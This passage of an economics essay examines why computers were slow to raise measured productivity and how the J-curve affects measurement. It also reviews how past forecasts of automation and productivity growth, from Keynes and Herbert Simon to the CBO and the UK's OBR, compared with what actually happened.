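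Measurement error could have grown because the economy shifted towards activities whose output is hard to measure, such as finance and other services. The economist Zvi Griliches found that these activities rose from 49.6 percent of private output in 1947–69 to 59.7 percent in 1969–90, and that their measured productivity growth was about 1.4 points a year lower than elsewhere. Multiplying the 10-point shift by the 1.4-point gap gives about 0.14 points a year, only about an eighth of the slowdown. New products are a more promising explanation, because statisticians add them to the price index late and miss the early years, when their prices fall fastest. David calculates from American supermarket data that new items may have grown from about 9 percent of the products on the shelves in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. It is hard to say how much growth this concealed.

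Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had a simpler answer: computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. In the standard method, called growth accounting, a type of equipment adds to output growth by its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. Between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. So

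0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year.

This delay explains why computers didn't speed up growth, but not why growth from other sources slowed. David and Moses Abramovitz estimate that total factor productivity growth fell from 1.45 percent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 percent in 1966–89.

David thought computers in 1987 were at the stage electric motors had reached in about 1900. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Companies had put personal computers on desks without changing how the work was organised, just as mill owners had first put motors in the basement. Many of the new machines were used like the simple terminals they had replaced, to pass data to and from an old mainframe. Software makers kept adding features that most people never used but had to learn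 to work around.

The economist Jack Triplett objected to the comparison with electricity because computing was getting cheaper much faster than power had. David replied with Sichel's figures, which put the fall in the real price of computer services at 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93 and that of electric power at 7.0 percent a year in 1899–1948. Triplett thought Sichel had understated the fall in computing prices, and he may well have been right, given how fast chips were improving. David's better reply is that the need to rebuild factories held them back for longer than the price of power did, and rebuilding doesn't automatically go faster when computers get cheaper.

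David and Wright, however, warned against reading too much into the parallel. Electric motors on machines spread at almost the same yearly rate in 1899–1914 as computers did in 1979–97, about 26 percent, but David and Wright thought this was probably a coincidence. In 1987, the history of the dynamo was a reason not to dismiss the computer, but people couldn't have used it to predict a productivity boom.

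### The surge of 1995–2004

US output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the previous two decades, partly because of computers.

Computers raise labour productivity both through their manufacture and through their use. If a factory uses the same labour and materials to build a computer that is twice as powerful, statisticians count that as more output. This raises total factor productivity (TFP) in the computer industry, and national TFP rises in proportion to the industry's size. When a bank or a warehouse buys more computing power for each employee, its output per hour rises, as a farm's does when it buys a second tractor. Sichel's formula measures this second effect.

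Stephen Oliner and Sichel applied the method to the late 1990s in a study published in 2000. Growth in output per hour had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. They attributed a little under half of that rise to the use of computers and about a quarter to the production of computers and the chips inside them, or roughly two thirds in total.

The remaining third was mostly faster TFP growth in the rest of the economy. Growth accounting can't show whether computers also caused this. If a shop chain uses its computers to reorganise its deliveries, the gain shows up as TFP in retailing, with nothing to link it to the computers. The method also assumes that computers earn only a normal return. So computers' real share could be larger than two thirds, but some of the last third may have had nothing to do with them.

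The surge lasted about nine years. Growth then slowed again, and in the 2010s output per hour rose by only about 1.5 percent a year. Growth has been somewhat faster since 2022.

The share of income that goes to computers is a clue to why the strong years ended. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) said this share rose from 2.5 to 3.1 percent of GDP during the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 percent. He explained that businesses kept buying more computing, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose. This is the Baumol effect again. For example, computing that earns 3 percent of income and grows by 20 percent a year adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, but only 0.2 points if it earns 2 percent of income and grows by 10 percent a year.

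### A hundred million times the computing power

Jones points out that a computer on a desk today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who use it are not 100 million times more productive. Computing power rose by more than 40 percent a year over that half-century. Income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had since 1870, and so nearly tripled.

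Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to weak links. A computer can instantly do a calculation that once took weeks, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. By the formulas from the first section, if computing had kept a constant 3 percent of spending however cheap it became, a gain of 100 million times would have multiplied output by 100,000,000^0.03, or about 1.7. That is far less than a tenfold gain, even though the constant share is a favourable assumption, since computing's share has fallen since 2000.

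The steady 2 percent growth rate doesn't show that computers did little, because nobody knows what growth would have been without them. Jones himself thinks that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that growth might have slowed if electricity, antibiotics and the computer had not come along one after another. The Conversable Economist blog, which discusses his article, similarly suggests that it may have taken an extraordinary run of inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. On that view, computers contributed a lot to growth without raising it above its trend.

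In a separate paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American businesses had kept using machines for the same tasks as in 1950, while the machines improved as fast as they actually did. In their model, 87 percent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Most growth came from raising s in the speed-up formula, the share of work that machines cover, rather than g, their speed at work they already did. If that holds for AI, a model that becomes ten times faster at writing code matters less than one that can take on work that people still do.

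### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may be an illusion created by how statisticians measure productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern, in which measured productivity dips before it climbs, the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It buys a new computer system and assigns 10 of them to redesign the business around it. That year the company produces 90 units with the same hours of work, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The 10 people also produced a better-organised company, but statisticians don't count that as output, though they would have counted an office building if the 10 had spent the year putting one up.

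The next year all 100 people are back at their normal work, and with the new system they produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28 percent in a year, from 90 to 115, but the true gain over the two years is 15 percent. So the statistics show too little growth while companies are investing in reorganisation and too much when that investment raises output. Measured TFP also stays too high for as long as the new system is in use, because the company's better organisation is a kind of capital that the statistics leave out of the inputs.

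This distorts measured growth only when the amount of invisible investment is changing. If the company had 10 people redesigning something every year, it would always look about 10 percent less productive than it is, but its measured growth rate would be right. A J-curve therefore requires a burst of reorganisation, which a new general-purpose technology might well cause.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate how much of this investment the statistics had missed, since nobody records it directly. If investors value a company that owns a lot of computers at far more than the replacement cost of its measured assets, the excess may reflect the training, software and ways of working that the company has built up around the computers. After adjusting for this, they estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. Syverson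 says the understatement can last well over a decade.

The estimate's reliability depends largely on whether high share prices reflect investment in reorganisation. Investors might also pay extra for a company because it has little competition, or because they are caught up in a bubble. Both arguably applied to computer-heavy companies around 2000. The estimated 15.9 percent is also less dramatic when spread over the forty years to 2017, roughly the age of the personal computer, because it comes to a little under 0.4 points a year.

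The J-curve is also hard to test while a technology is new. Syverson says that slow measured growth, even if it lasts, is not evidence that AI has no effect. That is true, but a technology that does very little would also produce slow measured growth, and the two cases may look the same for the first decade. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as heavy company spending on training and reorganisation.

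### How large the gains were

The table compares growth in the strong years with growth in the years before. The last column shows how much higher productivity was at the end of the strong years than it would have been at the earlier growth rate.

| Case | Strong years | Growth per year | Growth before | Extra gain by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, US manufacturing | 1919–29 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 53% |
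| TFP, British manufacturing | 1924–37 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Output per hour, whole US economy | 1995–2004 | nearly 3% | about 1.5% | 14% |

These extra gains are upper limits for the technology itself, since other changes also helped in each period, such as the end of mass immigration in the American 1920s. The first two rows cover only manufacturing, the part of the economy that electric motors changed most. Steam seems to have contributed less than either electricity or the computer. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts its contribution in the mid-19th century at 0.2 percentage points a year for twenty years and then 0.38 points for another twenty, or about 12 percent in all.

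American factories in the 1920s had the fastest productivity growth of the three. Their output per hour rose 5.6 percent a year, about 4.4 points above the earlier trend. At that rate, output per hour across the whole economy would have taken 42 years to rise tenfold, but even the factories didn't sustain it. Their output per hour grew by 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937, through the Depression, and by only 3.4 percent a year even in the boom years of 1948 to 1953.

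## Keynes in 1930 and the automation forecasts of the 1960s

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes cited a 40 percent rise in American factory output per head between 1919 and 1925. At that pace, output per head would grow about 270-fold in a century, but Keynes predicted only that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. He was writing as the Depression set in, when many people thought the age of rising prosperity was over.

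With four years left until 2030, average income per head, after inflation, is roughly seven times its 1930 level in the United States and nearly five times in Britain. Both figures are within the range Keynes forecast.

The forecast held up partly because it required only modest growth. Becoming four to eight times richer in a century takes growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Keynes thought technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1 percent a year, even with Europe's temporary troubles, and he assumed that roughly this rate would continue. If we read that rate as TFP growth, the formula in the first section converts it to growth of about 1.5 percent a year in output per hour, which compounds to a 4.4-fold increase in a century.

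Keynes was also lucky that income per head in the richest countries returned to its trend despite war and population growth. His larger hope, that humanity would have solved its "economic problem" by 2030, assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began in 1939, and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930.

Keynes's shorter-term forecast was less accurate. Keynes, who died in 1946, thought that "in our own lifetimes" farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort. American wheat growers achieved this reduction between 1930 and the late 1950s. But labour productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 2.5 percent a year after the war, and at that rate a fourfold gain takes 56 years.

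### The fifteen-hour week

In his 1930 essay, Keynes expected people to go on wanting some work, and suggested "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" as a way of sharing out what was left. People often quote the essay as a forecast that everyone would work fifteen hours a week by 2030, but Keynes was vaguer than that.

Keynes's predictions of a fifteen-hour week and a four- to eightfold rise in living standards were also hard to reconcile. Americans in the labour force worked an average of 2,440 hours in 1930, or 47 a week, according to the US National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). A fifteen-hour week would cut working time to about a third. For people to be four to eight times richer as well, with the same share of them in work, output per hour would have had to rise 12 to 25 times. That would require growth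 of 2.5 to 3.3 percent a year for a century, well above the rate he expected.

Working hours did fall for a while. The commission put them at 1,999 a year in 1964, or 38 a week. If the decline had continued at the same rate, Americans would be heading for about 26 hours a week in 2030, still far more than the fifteen Keynes predicted. Instead, it slowed sharply. Americans now work roughly 1,800 hours a year (about 35 a week), the British about 1,500, and Germans, whose hours are among the shortest in the rich world, about 1,350.

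Americans could work Keynes's fifteen-hour week if they accepted 1930 living standards. Output per hour is at least seven times what it was then, so fifteen hours of work now produce at least as much as 105 hours did in 1930, more than two full working weeks.

Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above others. He granted that relative needs might be insatiable, but expected people to turn to other things once they had met the absolute ones. He made little allowance for new goods, which may help explain why people haven't taken the leisure he predicted. A family living on a 1930 income today would have to do without most of modern medicine, air travel and the internet, and few people regard those as status symbols.

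Higher pay lets people afford more free time, but it also makes each free hour cost more in lost wages. Keynes wrote only about the first effect. The second seems to have nearly cancelled the first since the 1960s, at least in the United States.

Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* offers another explanation: working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have since taken most of the productivity gains, so many workers never received the income that would have let them cut back. This is probably part of the reason, but if it were the main one, the best-paid people should work the shortest hours, and in America they tend to work longer than average.

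### Herbert Simon's machines

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Machines could not do this in 1980. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, points out that the sentence about any work comes from a passage with a much milder conclusion. Simon thought that people would keep their jobs wherever they had a comparative advantage, meaning wherever machines were better than people by the smallest margin. Suppose a machine can check 100 invoices an hour to a clerk's one, and clean two rooms an hour to a cleaner's one. It is better at both. But an hour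 of cleaning costs the machine 100 invoices, so as long as machines are scarce, their owners will keep them on the invoices and pay people to clean. (The argument says nothing about how much people will earn, and it weakens if machines become so cheap that there are enough for the rooms too.)

Simon expected that in 1985 people would still do the work that calls for handling rough surroundings, dealing with others face to face, and solving unfamiliar problems. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Richard Langlois (2002), found that these predictions had held up remarkably well. They held up partly because Simon's forecast about the machines was wrong. In 1985 people did the cleaning and the face-to-face work because no machine could do either, so his theory of what happens when machines can do everything went untested.

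Simon also forecast incomes. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who feared that automation would end in a glut of goods, mocked Simon's growth rate. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes him as saying that family incomes would reach $112,000 by 2045 (in 1966 dollars), surely more than anyone could spend. In a letter of reply, Simon (1966) put average family income at $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and said he trusted people to find reasonable ways of spending far more. He wrote that the world's problems in his generation and the next were of scarcity rather than "intolerable abundance".

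He was right about scarcity, even more than he realized. Incomes that double every twenty years grow by 3.5 percent a year, which would have quadrupled them from 1966 to 2006. Output per hour, the main source of such growth, reached only about 2.2 times its 1966 level over that period.

### The Triple Revolution and the commission

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in March of that year. Its three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group expected cybernation to provide almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, so it asked for an income for everyone as a right, whether or not they had a job.

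The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year in 1961–63, faster than before, and expected growth to speed up further. Unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more so far in the 1960s. Of the 4.3 million jobs that appeared between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". With computers about to enter the service industries, the committee thought the private sector might create no significant number of new jobs.

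These figures came from an unusual few years. The American economy had two recessions between 1957 and 1961, and output per hour usually grows quickly in a recovery because firms increase production before they hire more workers. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books noted that growth in output per hour had risen from 2 percent a year in 1909–47 to about 3 percent since, but that the fastest growth, 5.7 percent a year, was on farms, which were shedding surplus workers. In manufacturing, where the robots were said to be, it was 2.5 percent. The essay also cited a survey of 1.3 million federal employees, whose agencies were among the heaviest users of computers. Over three years computers had displaced 1,628 of them, and at most 2 percent of those, about 30 people, had lost their jobs altogether.

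Congress set up the National Commission in August 1964 because it shared some of the worry. Its members included Robert Solow, who made his remark about computers and the productivity statistics in 1987. The commission explained that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of the labour force and output per hour, less any fall in average hours. Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, too slowly to stop unemployment rising. Taxes came down, growth reached 4.6 percent a year in 1960–65, and unemployment fell. It was 3.8 percent when the report came out in February 1966, according to the Conversable Economist blog, so the memorandum's forecast about jobs had proved wrong within two years.

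For the coming decade, the commission expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 percent a year and output per hour across the whole economy to grow not much faster than its postwar rate of 2.8 percent. It based its confidence partly on how slowly inventions spread. One of its studies, of 20 major innovations, found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 after the Second World War, and others then had to copy the product. Anything that would matter much by 1975 was therefore probably already on its way to market in 1966, when the commission could observe it.

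| | Growth in output per hour | Output per hour in 1988 (1966 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Triple Revolution committee | at least 3.5% a year | 213 or more |
| National Commission | about 2.8% a year | 184 |
| What happened | 3.1% a year to 1972, then 1.3% | 148 |

The comparison in the table is a little unfair to the commission, which was forecasting only one decade and was about 4 percent too high over that period. But it also thought growth might speed up moderately in the longer run, and growth instead fell by more than half. The alarmists, the optimists and the careful commission in the middle were arguing about how to cope with rapid productivity growth, and none of them foresaw that it would soon end.

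The employment forecasts did better. The commission, using projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected 88.7 million Americans to have jobs in 1975, up from 70.4 million in 1964, if the government kept unemployment at 3 percent. The actual number was about 86 million, in a deep recession with 8.5 percent unemployment. By 2000 it was about 137 million, nearly twice the 1964 level. Employment grew both when productivity rose quickly in the 1960s and when it rose slowly after 1973, so the link between productivity and jobs that both sides assumed is weak at best.

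### "The Year 2000"

The most ambitious forecast of the period was *The Year 2000*, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, writes that their big-picture scenarios were mostly "surprise-free projections", which extend current trends and assume that no crisis interrupts them. Kahn and Wiener warned that such a projection could be the most likely of a thousand and still be very unlikely, but they expected the basic trends of Western society to continue until at least 2000.

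The productivity trend lasted about five years after 1967. If output per hour had kept growing at its 1950–72 rate, it would have reached 2.7 times its 1967 level by 2000, but it a little less than doubled. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, thinks progress also fell short of earlier trends in most areas of technology. He writes that someone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

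Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45 percent came true, if an average rating of "Okay" or better counts as a success. The figure was about 80 percent in computers and communications and below half in the other fields. Among the best-rated forecasts were the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

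Albright suggests that steadily falling costs explain the difference. As computing got cheaper, more people could experiment with it, and their inventions lowered its cost further, which did not happen with nuclear excavation. The fall in computing costs was already visible in 1967.

Forty-five percent might be a respectable score for forecasts 33 years ahead, but it is hard to tell because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they thought of the same list. The two men were still grossly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they might have meant something weaker, but found that they had given even odds, "give or take a factor of five", to a second list of "less likely" innovations. That range covers probabilities from 17 to 83 percent, so they must have put everything on the main list above 83 percent.

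Their success with computers also shows that a correct forecast about a machine may reveal little about the economy. A well-informed person told in 1967 that computers would be everywhere in business by 2000 would presumably have expected faster growth. Instead, growth fell into the slump that Solow joked about. Simon was wrong about the machines but roughly right about the division of work. To forecast a machine's effect on output, one also has to know what share of work it takes over, what it costs, how long firms need to reorganise, and whether people want more of what has become cheap. An error in any of these can outweigh a correct guess about the technology.

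### Hit rates by horizon

The few studies that score large sets of technology forecasts differ on how fast accuracy falls over longer horizons. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14 percent of longer ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, cite that result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* and report a much better one of their own. They asked ten senior army scientists to grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s, some of them from a novel, about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The average score was 76 percent.

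| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various technologies, Fye and colleagues | up to 10 | happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Various technologies, Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Military technology, Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | a working system exists somewhere | 76% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, Albright | 33 | a panel's average rating | about 45% |

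Much of the gap comes from the different criteria in the third column. Fye's team required the event to fall within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, so a machine predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if any country had a tested prototype by 2020, even if no army had bought it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes well" into "will be available". A forecaster can do well on their test without knowing when a technology will spread, and productivity depends on that spread. The 14 percent is therefore probably the more relevant figure for predicting when output will rise.

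Both long-range studies found the same difference in forecast accuracy between kinds of technology. In the military sample, forecasts about sensing, communications and computing scored 87 percent on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65 percent. This is a reason to trust forecasts about software more than forecasts about robots, and a tenfold gain in output per hour needs advances in both technologies.

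These scores all leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and the other studies share it. A forecaster who made only safe predictions could score well while missing important inventions.

A forecaster's score also depends on who grades the forecasts. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight reports scores of about 67 percent for forecasts by himself, his colleagues and the editor of *The Futurist*, and 78 percent for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, by Kurzweil's own count. Albright's independent panel gave Kahn and Wiener a much lower score.

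### Why famous forecasts mislead

People remember forecasts that were strikingly wrong or right, and few quote the National Commission's forecast of 2.8 percent. The well-known forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what experts generally believed.

Some of the famous forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives reasons to doubt the reporter, who also called Alan Turing "Ronald". The choice of which forecasts to remember can also make forecasters look better than they were. Newspapers in 2014 celebrated the novelist Isaac Asimov for his 1964 predictions about that year, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that scored them.

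A survey gives a better sample of expert opinion than individual forecasts do. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Within 20 years was the answer of 27 percent, while 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said longer. Only about a quarter of the specialists were still as optimistic as Simon had been twelve years earlier.

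## Economists' forecasts from the computer boom to 2020

Unlike Simon, Kahn and Wiener, economists who forecast productivity for governments mostly don't try to predict what machines will do. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, they usually estimate trend productivity growth, which is the average yearly growth of output per hour with the ups and downs of the business cycle removed. They average or smooth past growth, then adjust the result by judgement. Finance ministries use this estimate to forecast tax receipts, so even small errors are expensive.

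The method works well while trend productivity growth is steady. Trend growth rose in the United States in about 1995 and fell again in about 2005, and it fell in Britain after the financial crisis of 2008. Each time, the official forecasters took years to adjust their forecasts.

### Missing the speed-up

*A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reviews what people believed at the time. In 1993 Paul Krugman wrote that either computers were less useful than claimed or their effect was still to come. He doubted that the effect was just delayed, and worried that productivity growth might fall further. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, projected that output per hour would grow by 1.2 percent a year for the next decade. The president's economic advisers published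 the same figure a month later, when the surge in productivity growth was already more than a year old.

The statistics did not yet show the jump in productivity growth. The first official estimate of 1996 productivity growth was 0.8 percent. A year later, after a new survey showed that people worked fewer hours than statisticians had thought, the estimate was 1.9 percent, and by 2007 it was 2.7 percent. Jorgenson and colleagues found that revisions of this size were typical.

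Some people did expect a speed-up. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, speculated that computers would raise productivity in the twenty-first century and "quite possibly in some of the remaining years" of the twentieth. He was right, but others had been saying much the same since the 1980s and had been wrong each year. In early 1997 there was no reason in the data to expect his forecast to do better than theirs.

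By January 2001 the CBO had raised its ten-year projection of productivity growth to 2.7 percent, more than double the figure of four years earlier. This greatly improved its budget outlook. In 1997 the CBO had projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007, but in 2001 it projected a surplus of $573 billion for that year. The government ran a deficit of about $160 billion in 2007. Tax cuts and wars explain much of the difference, but the CBO had warned that the outlook would be far worse if the productivity gains went away.

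### Forecasts made near the peak

After 2000, economists debated whether fast productivity growth would last, and most who wrote about it thought it would. Oliner and Sichel (2002) put the sustainable rate at between 2 and 2.75 percent a year and concluded that much of the surge, possibly all of it, could continue. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, DeLong (2003) also thought fast growth would probably last. He argued that in a standard growth model, growth would fall back only if the benefit to society from investing in computers suddenly dropped to almost nothing.

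The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. The last column shows approximate growth in output per hour at American businesses outside farming over roughly the decade after each forecast.

| Forecast | Central projection, per year | Stated range | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 1997 | 1.2% | – | 2.7% |
| CBO, 2001 | 2.7% | – | 2.3% |
| Oliner and Sichel, 2002 | – | 2–2.75% | 2.3% |
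| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2002 | 2.2% | 1.3–2.9% | 2.3% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2004 | 2.6% | – | 1.5% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2007 | 2.5% | 1.4–3.0% | 1.5% |

The forecasts of 2001 and 2002 were fairly good, partly by luck. They benefited from exceptionally fast growth in 2002 and 2003, and again in 2009 and 2010, when firms coming out of the recession produced more with fewer staff. The later forecasts, made with more evidence of fast growth, were about one percentage point too high. In 2002 Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh had expected 2.2 percent. After two more years of strong data, they raised this to 2.6 percent in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, just as the surge was ending. In a later draft Jorgenson and colleagues kept the central figure at 2.6 percent and gave a range of 1.4 to 3.2 percent.

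If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, higher at the end of 2019, according to *Understanding and addressing the modern productivity paradox*, a paper from the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future.

It is worth seeing how the 2007 projection was put together, because the authors published every ingredient. They assumed that the stock of buildings and machines would grow as fast as output, and then added up the other things that raise output per hour:

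| Source of growth | Points a year, central case | Points a year, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards computers and other more productive equipment | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making computers, software and the like | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| TFP growth in the rest of the economy | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| More education and experience among workers | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Land, which does not grow | −0.06 | −0.06 |
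| Sum | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| After firms invest in response (× 1.52) | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The multiplication in the last row reflects the bakery effect from the first section, in which each gain makes more equipment worthwhile, which raises output per hour further.

Almost all of these numbers are past averages rather than predictions about technology. The central case uses averages for 1990–2005, the optimistic case 1995–2005 and the pessimistic case 1973–95. The exception was computer chips, where the paper discussed at length whether manufacturers would launch a new generation every two years or every three. Slower progress in making computers accounts for only 0.1 points of the 1.1-point gap between the two cases, and nearly all the rest comes from firms' investment and from productivity in the rest of the economy.

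The paper found little evidence that the economy would return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s. Growth did slow to that pace, and the outcome was very close to the paper's pessimistic case. The forecast range was just wide enough to include it, but the central figure was much too high.

### Gordon's doubts in 2000

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. In 1998 he wrote that "there is something wrong with computers", pointing out that much of what people do with them adds nothing to output. In 2000 he attributed part of the 1995–99 speed-up to the temporary lift that output per hour usually gets in a boom. He attributed the rest, about 0.64 percentage points a year, entirely to making computers and buying more of them. By his account, none of the speed-up came from the wider gains that a general-purpose technology should bring, such as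 better-run shops and banks, and he called this a "profound disappointment".

For the next few years Gordon seemed to be wrong. Growth in computer investment collapsed after the dot-com crash, from 22 percent a year in 1995–2000 to under 2 percent in 2000–05. Yet growth in output per hour rose from 2.7 to 3.1 percent, and the extra gains came almost entirely from outside the computer industry. In 2004 he still thought the late 1990s had been exceptional, citing the one-time invention of the internet and the rush to replace equipment before 2000 for fear that old software would fail. He thought the inventions still to come were "second-rate". He and others also suspected that the gains after 2000 were partly cyclical, because hours worked were falling, which temporarily raises output per hour.

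Growth then fell, as he had expected, though anyone who had acted on his view in 2000 would have been wrong for about five years. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe his later view that the surge was a "onetime dividend" from installing computers across the economy. Part of his reasoning was less accurate. In the revised data that Jorgenson and colleagues used, TFP growth outside the computer industry contributed about 0.28 points of the late-1990s speed-up, so the wider gains were small but not zero.

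### Britain's missing recovery

When Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), began work in 2010, it expected growth in output per hour to return to about 2.2 percent a year, its pace in the decade before the financial crisis. This was a reasonable assumption, since British productivity had grown by an average of 1.9 percent a year from 1837 to 2007. Corlett (2017) notes in *'The rise of the robots' and 'productivity pessimism' can't both be right* that forecasters around the world shared the assumption, and that some expected a period of faster growth to make up lost ground.

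The expected recovery in productivity growth didn't come. In November 2017 the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, told the House of Commons that at each of the last 16 budgets and similar events the OBR had assumed productivity growth would return to about 2 percent a year. That day, according to CIPD's *Experts strike back* (2017), the OBR cut its forecast for GDP growth over the next five years from 7.5 to 5.7 percent. It now expected productivity to grow by no more than 1.2 percent a year, a change that Corlett says added £91 billion to forecast borrowing.

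The OBR cut its forecast again in March 2020, by 0.1 percentage points, partly because of Brexit (Thwaites and Christensen, *Trend setters*, 2025). By March 2025 it was forecasting growth of about 1.25 percent a year, which it justified as roughly halfway between the 2.2 percent of the decade before the crisis and the 0.5 percent of the decade after. Growth since the pandemic had been 0.1 percent a year. In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), the OBR said its successive forecasts had been too optimistic.

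In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast for GDP growth by another 0.3 percentage points because of weaker underlying productivity (OBR, *Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2025). It forecast GDP growth of 1.4 percent in 2026 and 1.5 percent in each of the four years after (BBC, *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*, 2025). It still expected trend productivity growth to rise, from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, 2025).

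Even these small differences in growth have a large effect on the public finances. Thwaites and Christensen estimated that a cut of 0.2 points in yearly growth would leave a £14 billion gap in the public finances by 2029–30, about as much as 2p on the basic rate of income tax would raise. The OBR calculates in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) that growth half a point lower than forecast could raise borrowing by £40 billion.

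The economists Andrew Martinez, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry showed that a much simpler method would have produced better forecasts. The OBR inherited a large model that the Treasury first built in the 1970s. Like most such models, it has a normal rate of growth built in and forecasts a return to that rate whenever growth falls below it. If growth drops permanently from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the model forecasts a recovery every year, and every five-year forecast ends with output per hour nearly 8 percent too high.

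Martinez and colleagues roughly reproduced the OBR's forecasts with a single equation whose long-run growth rate was fixed at just over 2 percent. They then let that rate vary by setting it to the average growth of the previous four years. *Forecasting* reports that the flexible version's typical error was on average over 75 percent smaller than the OBR's, and 84 percent smaller at five years ahead. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

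The original test used the latest figures for hours worked, which nobody had at the time of the forecasts, though revisions to hours are much smaller than revisions to output. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) updated the test to 2025 in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, using a two-year average and only the figures available when the OBR made each forecast. On that longer record, the two approaches did about equally well up to two and a half years ahead, and the simple one did increasingly better beyond that.

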